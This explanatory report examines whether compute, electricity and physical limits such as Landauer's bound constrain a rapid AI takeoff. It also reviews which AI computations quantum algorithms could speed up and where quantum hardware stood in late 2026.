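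Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that demand for chips still exceeds supply, and the price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Newer chips partly make up for the shortage because they have better memory and faster connections as well as more raw speed. The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute grew 2.6-fold, so the number of automated researchers a company can run may rise faster than its compute.

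### Whether there will be enough electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. That is about 1.7% of the world total of 28,600 TWh given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Data centres' current use is uncertain, since Our World in Data cites a higher estimate of 788 TWh, which includes cryptocurrency mining.

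The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030. Its report *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that consumption by AI-focused data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow by about 25% a year. The power needed to train a frontier model has grown much faster so far, roughly doubling every year, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. If this continued, American AI data centres alone could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, not far below the average use of all American industry in 2025.

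These two forecasts are hard to reconcile. The IEA's 950 TWh is an average of 108 gigawatts for all the world's data centres, including the many that have nothing to do with AI. Under the other forecast, American AI data centres alone would use most of that unless they stood idle much of the time.

The IEA points to shortages of gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips, and long waits to connect to the grid. Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably find the power anyway, because electricity costs little compared with the chips that use it. A company that can afford the chips can usually afford to build its own power supply. Elon Musk's xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into service in 122 days. Data centres could also use less power when demand on the grid is highest. If they gave up 0.25% of their yearly consumption at those times, the existing American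 grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts.

Engineers have not yet shown that this works at large scale, and a 140-megawatt site is small compared with the 10 gigawatts that a single training run might need by 2030. The largest American power station produces about 7 gigawatts, so a company would have to spread such a run over several sites. Electricity therefore looks more likely to delay new data centres than to stop their growth.

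Computing capacity could still grow a lot even under the IEA's slower forecast. In the largest data centres, capacity per watt has been growing about 1.4-fold a year. If that continued and power for AI grew by 25% a year, computing capacity would grow about 1.8-fold a year.

None of these limits would prevent an explosion in 2027, since the chips for it are already in use or on order. They matter more for forecasts that AI will automate research around 2030 or later. By then, growth may have slowed both in compute and in the software gains that Gundlach and colleagues found only in ever-larger models. Hardware supply also can't increase quickly to meet a surge in demand, because a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

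### How much room physics leaves

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how far effective compute could rise if factories, laws and budgets were no obstacle. The paper, a rough research note published by Forethought, gives improvements in powers of ten, so an improvement of 3 means a thousandfold increase.

| Source of improvement | Room left, in powers of ten |
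|---|---|
| Better software | About 13 |
| Better chips of the present kind | About 2 |
| Better chips of any kind that erases bits | About 6 in total |
| More chips, using solar energy that reaches the Earth | About 5 |
| More chips, using all the energy the Sun emits | About 9 more |

The software figure starts from the human brain, which performs about 10²⁴ operations during a lifetime of learning. The researchers assumed that GPT-6, which did not exist yet, would take 10²⁹ operations to train. If each operation were as useful in the model as in the brain, the brain would learn 100,000 times (5 powers of ten) more efficiently.

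They then argued that software could do far better than a brain. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, and much of what they see and hear teaches them little. Evolution also found the brain's learning methods by blind search, and those methods had to work in a body. The researchers put the possible gain from better data and methods at between 4 and 12 powers of ten. That brings the total to between 9 and 17 powers of ten, with a midpoint of 13.

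The top of that range is 100 million times the bottom, and most of the width comes from a calculation by Davidson that was still unpublished. The starting point is also doubtful. The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure, that of xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If a model equal to a person needed only that much, the gap between software and the brain would be 500-fold instead of 100,000-fold, and the midpoint would fall from 13 to about 11. But the estimate covers only training efficiency, so gains in the efficiency of running models could add to it.

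The first chip figure relies on an Epoch AI estimate that present technology could become about 200 times more energy-efficient. At the 1.4-fold yearly improvement seen in the largest data centres, a gain of that size would take about 15 years. The second figure comes from the physics of erasing information.

The figures for more chips are based on two assumptions. The first is that AI's share of the world's electricity, which Davidson and colleagues put at 0.1–0.3%, could grow 100-fold. The second is that solar power could increase the total supply 3,000-fold. Some of the growth in AI's share has already happened. AI now draws tens of gigawatts, and 20 gigawatts running all year would be about 0.6% of the world's electricity.

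Software alone probably has enough room for an explosion. In the earlier example with an r of 1.39, progress became ten times faster after nine doublings, which is less than 3 powers of ten. But the slow case based on the GATE model needed 42 doublings, or 12.6 powers of ten. That barely fits within the central estimate and is well beyond the low one.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing information must produce heat. A memory cell that holds an unknown bit can be in either of two states. Erasing it puts the cell in one state, whichever it was in before. The number of possible states has halved, and the second law of thermodynamics allows this only if the surroundings become more disordered by at least as much. The least heat that does this is:

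E = k × T × ln 2

*T* is the temperature in kelvin, *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), and ln 2 is about 0.693. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, erasing one bit therefore releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

To compare this with an AI chip, we need to know how many bits each operation erases. Davidson and colleagues assume that the chip works with 8-bit numbers. Multiplying two of them and keeping an 8-bit answer turns 16 bits into 8, which erases 8 bits. They round this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, so the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation. They estimate that today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, or use 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, which is 3.5 million times the minimum.

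The true gap could be larger or smaller. Less than half of the power in an AI data centre reaches the chips, so for the whole building the gap is more than 7 million. But the minimum applies to a device that erases bits extremely slowly, and a fast, reliable one needs more energy. If it needed 50 times the minimum, chips could improve only about 70,000-fold. Even that would take more than 30 years at the recent rate of improvement.

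### The argument between Noosphere89 and Gwern

In *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, the LessWrong user Noosphere89 used this limit to argue against a fast takeoff. The forum's index page, *Singularity*, dates the post to 23 July 2022. The essayist Gwern Branwen made the main objection in the comments.

Noosphere89 called the Landauer limit a "firebreak" against fast takeoff. Under scaling laws, a much more intelligent system needs much more compute, and the limit means that more compute on an ordinary computer needs more energy. An AI slightly smarter than people therefore could not become vastly smarter in hours or weeks by rewriting itself, because it would have to acquire power stations and chips, which would take years. Noosphere89 made an exception for quantum and reversible computers.

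Gwern used an example to show that physical limits are too distant to constrain anything. One such limit allows a kilogram of matter 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. At that rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth could perform about 3 × 10⁷⁵ operations a second, roughly 10⁵⁷ times as many as the fastest machine of 2022. Gwern first gave the answer as 3 × 10⁶⁵, then admitted that the error was deliberate and asked whether Noosphere89 had noticed. If an error by a factor of 10¹⁰ makes no difference to the argument, the argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

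Noosphere89 replied that Gwern had used the limit for quantum computers, and that the limit for ordinary computers is about 35 powers of ten lower. The correction is fair, but even the lower limit is too far away to act as a firebreak. On the figures above, the same electricity could in principle supply 3.5 million times as much computing as it does today. The compute used to train frontier models has grown only about 10,000-fold since 2020, which was enough to produce the systems that now worry people.

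The argument also treats scaling laws as fixed, but another commenter pointed out that an AI might design a network with a better exponent. If a new design doubled both exponents in the Chinchilla formula, halving the removable error would take about 10 times as much compute instead of 91. Landauer's limit applies to each erased bit, so software could still reach the same result in fewer operations.

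Noosphere89's argument about the time it takes to build chips and power stations was stronger, but those delays don't depend on the Landauer limit.

Gwern makes a similar case about the difficulty of problems in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Some critics argue that many problems become so much harder as they grow that even an enormous computer could solve only slightly larger ones. Gwern replies that they overlook more efficient programs and extra resources, and that a small advantage in intelligence can bring a large reward. For instance, a trader who predicts prices slightly better than everyone else may take most of the profit. Noosphere89 shared the essay on LessWrong two weeks after their exchange.

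### Why quantum computers don't escape the limit

A computer can avoid Landauer's minimum if it never erases information. Most ordinary logic erases some. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. Three of the four inputs give 0, so the inputs can't be recovered from a 0. A reversible gate keeps enough information to run backwards. A computer made of such gates could finish a calculation, copy out the answer, then undo every step to return its memory to the starting state. This needs more memory and roughly twice as many steps, and the heat approaches zero only as the machine runs more and more slowly.

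Engineers could in principle build a reversible computer from ordinary bits, but quantum gates are inherently reversible. Each gate has an exact inverse. The Hadamard gate, for example, is its own inverse, so applying it twice to 0 gives 0 again. A quantum calculation therefore erases no information while the gates are running.

The rest of the process does involve erasing. Before each calculation, the machine has to set its qubits to 0 whatever state the last calculation left them in, which is erasure in Landauer's sense. Measurements leave ordinary records, which the computer must eventually delete to make room for new ones. Error correction repeats both steps, perhaps a million times a second. In each round, the machine measures extra qubits to find where noise has caused errors, then resets those qubits. Every round produces new information about the noise, and the machine can't store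 it all forever.

Cooling the computer doesn't avoid this limit. Many quantum computers run at about 0.01 kelvin, where erasing a bit releases 30,000 times less heat than at room temperature. But a refrigerator has to move that heat into a room at 300 kelvin, and even a perfect one would release 30,000 joules there for every joule it removed. The two factors cancel, so erasing a bit still takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

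This minimum is tiny. If a machine with a million physical qubits reset half of them a million times a second, Landauer's limit would require only about a billionth of a watt, while its refrigerators and control electronics would use many kilowatts. For the foreseeable future, then, a quantum computer could save energy only on problems it can solve in far fewer steps than an ordinary computer.

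## Which AI computations a quantum computer could speed up

A quantum computer could save time only by taking fewer steps, because each of its steps is slow. Ordinary chips run through billions of cycles a second, whereas proposed error-corrected quantum computers would run through thousands to millions, according to *The Fast for the Curious* (2025). *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of an American workshop, says current quantum technology is unlikely to become faster per step. The time saved would therefore depend on how much a quantum computer could reduce the number of steps for a given problem.

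| Size of speedup | Quantum steps for a problem that takes an ordinary computer a trillion | Known examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Perhaps a few thousand | Simulating molecules, breaking some widely used codes |
| Quartic | 1,000 | A few specialised problems |
| Quadratic | 1 million | Searching, many kinds of optimisation |
| None | A trillion | Most everyday computing |

The exponential row looks no better than the quartic one at this size, but an exponential speedup becomes far larger than a quartic one as problems grow. Exponential speedups also need a problem with the right structure. Without it, the gain can be at most quartic, according to a proof cited in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023). For a quantum computer to transform AI, somebody would have to find a structure in AI's main calculations that it can exploit.

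### Grover's search

Most quadratic speedups come from an algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996. It searches a list that has no useful order, such as the possible values of a password. With *N* candidates, it works like this:

1. Give every candidate the same amplitude, 1/√N.
2. Check all the candidates in superposition and reverse the sign of the right answer's amplitude.
3. Reflect every amplitude about the average, so that one lying a certain distance below the average moves the same distance above it.
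4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 0.79 × √N times, then measure.

With four candidates, each amplitude starts at ½. Step 2 changes the right one to −½, which makes the average ¼. The three wrong amplitudes are ¼ above the average, so the reflection moves them to ¼ below it, which is 0. The right one is ¾ below the average, so it moves to ¾ above it, which is 1. After this single round, a measurement gives the right answer with certainty, whereas an ordinary search might need three checks.

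In a longer list, each early round adds about 2/√N to the right answer's amplitude, so the number of rounds grows with √N. The 50-bit password from the introduction would take about 26 million rounds instead of up to a quadrillion checks. *The Quantum Internet (Technical Version)* (2025) notes that this square-root gain is the best possible for a search of this kind, and that it doubles how deep a program can search a tree in the same number of steps. A program that could look ten moves ahead in a game could then look twenty ahead. This would help with planning if quantum steps were as fast as ordinary ones.

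### When a square-root gain pays off

Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, worked out how long a calculation must run before the quantum computer wins. If the quantum computer needs *M* checks, the ordinary one needs *M*². Let t_Q be the time for one quantum check and t_C the time for one ordinary check. The two computers finish together when M × t_Q = M² × t_C, which means M = t_Q ÷ t_C. The run then takes:

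break-even time = t_Q² ÷ t_C

A very simple check, made of only 100 logic operations, would take an estimated 17 milliseconds on a quantum computer and 33 nanoseconds on an ordinary processor. The quantum computer would break even after about 520,000 of its checks, or 2.4 hours, and the ordinary processor would be faster on anything shorter.

Comparing a quantum computer with a single processor favors the quantum computer, though, because an ordinary search is easy to divide among many processors. Against 3,000 processors, the quantum computer would have to run for close to a year to break even. Adding quantum computers helps much less than adding ordinary processors. If 10,000 quantum computers each search a ten-thousandth of the list, they finish only 100 times faster than one searching the whole list.

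| Speedup | Break-even against 1 processor | Against 1,000 | Against 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2.4 hours | 100 days | 280 years |
| Cubic | 12 seconds | 6.4 minutes | 3.4 hours |
| Quartic | 1.4 seconds | 14 seconds | 2.3 minutes |

Babbush and colleagues all worked at Google's quantum laboratory, and one of them, Hartmut Neven, later made the case for quantum AI with Maria Spiropulu. Using assumptions that favour the quantum computer, they found a break-even time for a more realistic optimisation problem of 320 days against one processor and 880 years against a thousand. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) reviews several studies and likewise concludes that the overhead of error correction usually cancels quadratic gains.

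Faster quantum hardware would greatly change these figures, because the break-even time falls with the square of the speed. A break-even time of 100 days would fall to one day if quantum logic ran 10 times faster, and to about 15 minutes if it ran 100 times faster. A first takeoff might supply the engineers for such an improvement, so today's slow designs don't rule out quadratic gains forever.

A bigger problem for AI is that each check takes a huge amount of computation. Grover's algorithm has to run each check in superposition, so an ordinary chip can't do the work. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that a hypothetical future quantum computer with 10,000 logical qubits could do about 10,500 low-precision multiplications a second. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, does 195 trillion a second. A language model with 100 billion weights needs about 100 billion multiplications for each token,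 so the quantum computer would take about 110 days to produce one token.

If a search used such a model to judge each candidate, the quantum computer would need 19 billion checks to break even with a single A100. At 110 days per check, this would take 5.6 billion years. A quantum computer a thousand times faster would still need 5,600 years. Grover's algorithm could therefore help only with searches with very short checks, such as some logic puzzles and scheduling problems. Hoefler and colleagues calculate that for a quadratic speedup to pay off within about two weeks, each check could contain at most 68 elementary logic operations.

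### Quantum linear algebra

Language models spend most of their time multiplying by matrices, which are grids of numbers, so many people were hopeful when Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm for matrix problems in 2009. Their HHL algorithm solves sets of linear equations. For suitable matrices, its number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of equations, while an ordinary computer needs at least one step per equation to read them.

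HHL starts by storing the known side of the equations as amplitudes. Twenty qubits have about a million amplitudes, enough for a million equations. The algorithm then splits this list into components along directions in which the matrix only stretches or shrinks. For example, if a matrix doubles everything horizontally and quadruples everything vertically, and the result is (6, 8), dividing 6 by 2 and 8 by 4 gives the original, (3, 2). HHL does this division for all the directions at once, even when they are hard to find. It leaves a quantum state whose amplitudes are proportional to the solution.

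Most of the matrix's entries should be zero, or it should have some other compact description, and its stretching factors must not differ too much. For machine learning, getting data into and out of the quantum computer is a more serious obstacle.

A model's weights have no short formula, so the quantum computer has to load them one by one. Hoefler and colleagues estimate that their future machine could take in one gigabit a second, a ten-thousandth of an ordinary chip's rate. It would need about 27 minutes to load 100 billion weights of 16 bits each, while the chip would need 0.16 seconds. Quantum random access memory (QRAM) is supposed to avoid this delay. But *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ordinary processors needed to keep such a memory working could often solve the problem themselves.

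Reading the answer is just as hard. If the solution is a list of a million numbers, each measurement returns only a position in the list, and positions holding larger numbers are more likely to come up. Getting all million numbers, as a company training a model would need to do if they were its weights, would mean running the algorithm at least a million times. HHL can still be useful to an engineer who wants one summary figure, such as the total heat given off by part of a circuit.

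Sometimes an ordinary computer can match the quantum algorithm. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products, which seemed exponentially faster than any ordinary method. Two years later Ewin Tang found an ordinary algorithm that removed the exponential gap.

Tang examined the quantum algorithm's assumption that customers' ratings were stored in a special data structure, which it needed to load them quickly. The same structure lets an ordinary computer draw ratings at random, with larger ones more likely to appear. Because customers' tastes also tend to follow fairly few patterns, a modest sample is enough to find them. The quantum algorithm remained faster, but by a smaller, polynomial factor.

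Researchers soon used the same idea to match several other quantum algorithms for machine learning. It works for matrices dominated by a few patterns, so it doesn't affect HHL in general. But it means that a quantum algorithm with a convenient way to load data should be compared with an ordinary algorithm that has an equally convenient one.

### An exponential saving in memory

Zhao and colleagues, who include Neven, have found a way to avoid QRAM. Their quantum computer uses each piece of data once to change its quantum state slightly, then discards the data.

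Suppose some items in a list of 1,000 are marked, and a quantum computer has to reverse the sign of each marked item's amplitude, as in the second step of Grover's algorithm. Amplitudes are complex numbers, so they can be rotated, and a rotation of 180 degrees reverses the sign. The computer receives 100,000 random examples, each consisting of an item and a label showing whether it is marked. Each time a marked item comes up, the computer rotates that item's amplitude by 1.8 degrees. Each item comes up about 100 times, so the amplitude of each marked item rotates by about 180 degrees in total.

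This works well only for algorithms that use the operation a few times. Using it *Q* times takes *Q*² times as many examples, because each use also has to be more accurate. Grover's algorithm on a list of *N* items uses it about √N times and would need about *N*² examples, far more than checking the list one item at a time would take.

For some other tasks, a quantum computer needs exponentially less memory. Zhao and colleagues prove this for solving linear equations, sorting data into two categories and finding the main pattern in a dataset. An ordinary computer would need almost enough memory to hold the whole problem, while the quantum computer's memory grows with a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. In simulations with film reviews and gene activity, fewer than 60 logical qubits were enough for tasks that would take an ordinary computer 10,000 to a million times as much memory.

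The proof doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about which problems are hard, so it is strong evidence that quantum computers can help with ordinary data. But the advantage it proves is in memory, and AI companies have plenty of memory for their text. Ten trillion tokens fit into about 40 terabytes, or a few hard drives. The quantum computer still has to go through all the examples, and Zhao and colleagues say that an ordinary computer with enough memory might well finish sooner. The tasks are also much simpler than training an LLM. The method looks more useful for experiments that produce too much data to store, such as those at particle colliders.

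### Why trainable quantum circuits lose their signal

Researchers can build a quantum version of a neural network instead of looking for a faster way to run existing ones. This version is a circuit whose gates have adjustable angles, which serve as weights. An ordinary computer runs the circuit many times, estimates how the error would change if each angle changed slightly, and adjusts the angles to reduce the error.

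In large circuits, that change is often too small to detect. A deep circuit with random starting angles spreads the quantum state over an enormous number of amplitudes. Adjusting one angle shifts many of them, but the shifts almost cancel in the final average. Researchers call this a barren plateau because the error stays nearly the same whichever way the angles are adjusted, so the training software can't determine which adjustments would reduce it.

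The signal typically halves for every two qubits added. With 50 qubits it would be about 1/2²⁵, or 3 parts in 100 million. Measurement results are random, so detecting a signal that small takes about 2⁵⁰ runs. A machine that completed a million runs a second would need about 36 years to work out how to adjust a single angle.

Ordinary networks don't have this difficulty, because their software calculates the corrections exactly. It also calculates them for all the weights together, using about twice the computation needed to run the model. A quantum circuit usually needs separate runs for each angle, which would be very slow with billions of angles.

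Researchers can avoid barren plateaus by using shallow circuits, choosing better starting angles or building a known symmetry of the problem into the design. But many of the circuits that reliably avoid plateaus are simple enough for an ordinary computer to simulate, which removes the reason for using quantum hardware. Nobody has proved that this is true of all such circuits, so there might be a useful design that avoids plateaus and is still too hard for an ordinary computer to simulate.

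### Whether any known algorithm speeds up a language model

No known quantum algorithm would train or run a whole LLM faster than ordinary chips once we count the time to load the weights and read out the results. Several papers have proposed parts of such an algorithm.

In the most direct attempt, *Quantum linear algebra is all you need for Transformer architectures* (2024), Guo, Yu and colleagues designed quantum versions of all the main parts of a transformer, including attention. Their algorithm only runs a model that is already trained, and it starts with the weights in "block encodings", quantum circuits that contain a matrix as part of a larger reversible operation. Making these circuits from billions of trained weights brings back the loading problem. Guo and colleagues discuss the challenges and the potential for a quantum advantage, but don't show that there would be one in practice.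 *A Survey of Quantum Transformers* (2025) describes designs of this type as mainly for future error-corrected machines.

Language models also produce text one token at a time, which suits quantum computers badly. An ordinary computer keeps its intermediate results for the earlier tokens and reuses them for the next one. A quantum computer has to measure its state to produce a token, and the measurement destroys the state, so it would have to prepare the state again for every token.

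For training, the algorithm that Spiropulu and Neven cite offers the largest theoretical speedup, but it needs QRAM and works only for certain networks. In reinforcement learning, researchers have found quadratic speedups in how an agent chooses its actions, but the agent still has to wait for its environment to respond. For example, an LLM learning to program has to wait for an ordinary computer to run its code.

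Other projects put small quantum circuits inside ordinary models. *Multi-head Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) replaces transformer blocks in a 30-billion-parameter LLM with modules designed for today's noisy quantum processors. *Accelerating the drive towards energy-efficient generative AI with quantum computing algorithms* (2025) lists proposals for almost every stage of a model's life cycle, from adjusting weights with Grover's algorithm to removing unneeded neurons. One demonstration used a small teaching set of handwritten digits. These projects explore what quantum circuits can do inside a model, but a speedup would have to reduce the total time needed to train or run it.

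The clearest figures on running time come from *Quantum-Inspired Self-Attention in a Large Language Model* (2026), which compares several kinds of attention in small language models. The quantum versions predicted text somewhat better than ordinary attention, and some had fewer parameters. But they were simulated on ordinary computers, where training took orders of magnitude longer, so these times are little guide to the speed of real quantum hardware. A "quantum-inspired" version, designed for ordinary chips, was 2.6 times slower than ordinary attention when producing text. The better predictions may not hold at a larger scale, since the models in one comparison represented each token by only 16 numbers, whereas leading models use thousands.

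### Learning from quantum experiments

*Quantum advantage in learning from experiments*, by Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues, proves the exponential advantage that prompted the LessWrong thread on hard takeoff. The paper compares two ways to study an unknown quantum state. In a conventional experiment, scientists measure each copy of the state separately and analyse the results on an ordinary computer. In a quantum-enhanced experiment, they store copies in a quantum memory and measure them together.

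In one task, the learner has to estimate the size of a property chosen from an exponentially long list, and finds out which property only after taking the measurements. Conventional experiments need on the order of 2ⁿ copies of an *n*-qubit state, or about a million for 20 qubits. With joint measurements, the number of copies doesn't grow with *n*.

The difference arises because measuring one quantum property can change others, so nobody can measure all the properties of a single copy. For the properties in this task, swapping the order of two conflicting measurements introduces a minus sign in the mathematics. With a pair of copies, the minus sign appears twice and cancels, so one joint measurement can give information about all the properties. The cancellation also hides whether each property is positive or negative, which is why the task requires only its size.

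Huang and colleagues tested this with up to 40 qubits on Google's Sycamore processor. Even with noise, the joint measurements needed far fewer experiments than the theoretical minimum for the conventional method. An ordinary algorithm like Tang's can't remove this advantage, because it would have to look up entries in a precise description of the state, and obtaining that description would take exponentially many experiments.

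This isn't possible with text, because reading a document doesn't disturb it and a company can copy it any number of times. No information in the text therefore requires a joint quantum measurement to extract. The proof is also about the number of experiments needed, not computing time.

### Why uncomputable problems are beside the point

There is also a philosophical argument that quantum computers cannot contribute to a singularity at all, whatever algorithms people discover. It goes roughly like this:

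1. Artificial superintelligence depends on growth in computing power.
2. Some problems are impossible for any ordinary computer, however fast.
3. To bring about superintelligence, quantum computers would have to get past that barrier.
4. Physics gives them no way to do so.

The second step is a theorem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, somebody could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts. The fourth step is also sound, as far as anyone knows. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer if it has enough time and memory, so a quantum computer can't solve any problem that an ordinary one can't.

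The third step is wrong. A takeoff needs faster progress on problems that computers can already solve. A chip a thousand times faster than today's could not solve Turing's problem either, but it would let a company run a thousand times as many AI researchers. If the argument worked, it would show that no improvement in ordinary chips could help produce superintelligence.

A more careful version of the objection is about speed, and concerns problems that are very slow to solve rather than impossible. Computer scientists generally believe that quantum computers can't quickly solve the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose answers are easy to check. But AI doesn't depend on perfect solutions to such problems. Finding the best possible weights for a neural network can be extremely hard in the worst case, and developers succeed because good weights are enough. The case against a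 quantum takeoff therefore has to rest on the actual calculations in AI research. The lack of a suitable quantum algorithm for those calculations is much stronger evidence than any limit on what computers can solve in principle.

### New algorithms from AI in 2026

That evidence could change, because people have been looking for quantum algorithms for only about forty years and now use AI in the search. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that one of its internal models had found. It concerns lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Several new encryption standards rely on certain lattice problems being hard to solve, which people had expected to be true even for quantum computers.

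The new algorithm runs in "quasi-polynomial" time, which grows much more slowly than an exponential but faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, calls the scale of the attack "galactic". Against the current standards, the attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits likewise explains that it doesn't break those standards (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

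An algorithm can be better in theory and worse in practice. As an invented example, suppose the old method takes 2ⁿ steps and the new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)⁴. At *n* = 1,000, the exponent is 1,000 for the old method and nearly 10,000 for the new one, so the new method is far slower. The two take the same number of steps at *n* = 65,536, and above that the new method is faster.

CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, though it is unclear whether the improvements will make it practical. The algorithm exploits the repeating structure of particular lattices, and Anthropic found no better quantum attack on lattices that lack this structure. This fits the general rule that large quantum speedups need structure. Still, an AI found a kind of speedup that human experts had missed, so the lack of a known quantum algorithm for training LLMs is weaker evidence that none exists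 than it was a year ago.

Human researchers have also looked for faster lattice algorithms, with less success. *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, August 2026) presented a method that would have efficiently solved several lattice problems, including ones without special structure. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry then published a theorem against the approach and said they knew of no repair that would meaningfully avoid it. Simon posted a revised version in October, but the three have not withdrawn their result.

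AI has also improved ordinary algorithms, which can reduce the quantum lead. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that they satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ checks, and Grover's algorithm reduces this to about 2^(n/2), or 1.41ⁿ. In 1999 Uwe Schöning found an ordinary method that uses the structure of the problem and takes only about 1.33ⁿ steps. Combining it with Grover's idea gives a quantum method that takes about 1.15ⁿ steps.

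All these numbers grow exponentially, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that no ordinary algorithm for 3-SAT could avoid such growth. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an ordinary algorithm in which the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. For large enough problems, it therefore needs fewer steps than either Grover's algorithm or the quantum version of Schöning's method.

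However, "large enough" may be far beyond any practical size. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version is a plain search through every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a problem, so Grover's algorithm still needs fewer steps than OpenAI's on every real input.

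Neither the lattice algorithm nor the 3-SAT algorithms would speed up AI research today. An automated research workforce might find a quantum method for training neural networks, but it might also find a classical method that makes the quantum one unnecessary, as Tang did for recommendation systems.

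## When quantum computers will be large enough, and whether a separate takeoff would follow

No known quantum algorithm would speed up the training of a language model, so a quantum takeoff would more plausibly come from simulating molecules and materials. Today's quantum computers make too many errors to simulate any substance that industry needs help with. IBM plans a much more reliable machine for 2029, but according to published estimates, useful tasks would need about ten times as many logical qubits as it would have.

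### Where the machines stand in late 2026

Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, estimated an error rate of about 0.18% for each two-qubit operation on one of IBM's best superconducting chips. At that rate, a calculation is more likely than not to contain an error after about 385 such operations, while useful simulations need billions of them.

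An error-correcting code's distance is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored information without any check detecting them. A distance-3 code can correct any single error, and a distance-7 code can correct any three. Larger codes help only if physical errors are rare enough, because the extra qubits also add more errors.

Google passed this threshold in 2024 with the surface code, a grid in which a logical qubit of distance *d* takes 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits. Each increase of 2 in the distance slightly more than halved the error rate, which reached about 1 in 700 per round of checks at distance 7. If that pattern held, an error rate of 1 in 100 million would require distance 39, or about 3,000 physical qubits per logical qubit. If better hardware cut errors tenfold at each step, distance 19 and about 700 physical qubits would be enough. Improving qubits can therefore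 matter as much as adding more of them. *Surface Code Scaling on IBM Heavy-Hex Heron Processors* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that researchers have now passed the threshold on IBM chips too, although IBM did not lay out those chips for the surface code.

Newer codes need fewer physical qubits for each logical qubit. In December, Potter (2026), in *Real-time decoding of quantum kirigami for fast computation with a high-rate code*, described error-corrected calculations on Helios, Quantinuum's 98-qubit trapped-ion computer. Thirty physical qubits held eight logical ones at distance 3, where the surface code would have needed 72, not counting the qubits used for checking. An Nvidia chip worked out the errors while the calculation ran, and the machine could perform every type of operation a general quantum computer needs. But eight logical qubits have only 256 amplitudes, so any laptop can simulate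 them.

Machines built from atoms or ions are also slow. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) assumes that one logical operation takes 0.5 to 1.25 milliseconds, depending on how quickly the machine measures its atoms. A superconducting machine that checked for errors every microsecond could do the same operation in about 25 microseconds. A hundred million operations in a row would take 42 minutes on the superconducting machine and 14 to 35 hours on the atomic one.

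### IBM's claim of quantum advantage

On 30 July, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced that they had demonstrated quantum advantage, meaning a calculation that the leading classical methods cannot do. Such claims are hard to check because ordinary computers cannot repeat the calculation to confirm the answer.

Martiel and colleagues found a way to check the quality of the result indirectly:

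1. They built a circuit from Clifford gates, a set of quantum operations that ordinary computers can simulate easily. This let them measure how close the chip's output came to the ideal.
2. They used extra qubits to look for errors and kept only the runs in which no check found one.
3. They added T gates, which make a circuit hard to simulate, but only in places where the gates would not disturb the checks.
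4. Since the checks still caught the same errors, the quality of the easy circuit gave a minimum for the quality of the hard one.

The original experiment had 70 qubits in a line, not counting those used for checking, and 468 T gates. Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, simulated it by working along the line instead of forwards in time. They never had to store more than 2³⁵ numbers at once, compared with 2⁷⁰ for a full list of amplitudes. Using 256 Nvidia chips, they took 37 minutes to calculate the probability of every output IBM had published. Their results agreed with IBM's estimate of the experiment's accuracy.

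IBM responded by joining the ends of the line into a ring, which blocked this shortcut. The new experiment had 64 qubits and 314 T gates. Manabe, Gu and Pan thought it was beyond the exact methods they had considered, and became co-authors of IBM's revised paper.

In November, Qiu, Qing and colleagues reproduced the ring experiment on eight Nvidia chips (*Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, 2026). They produced the same number of samples in 864 seconds, compared with 870 for the quantum computer. Their samples were also better, with a guaranteed fidelity of at least 0.908, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.349 for IBM's machine.

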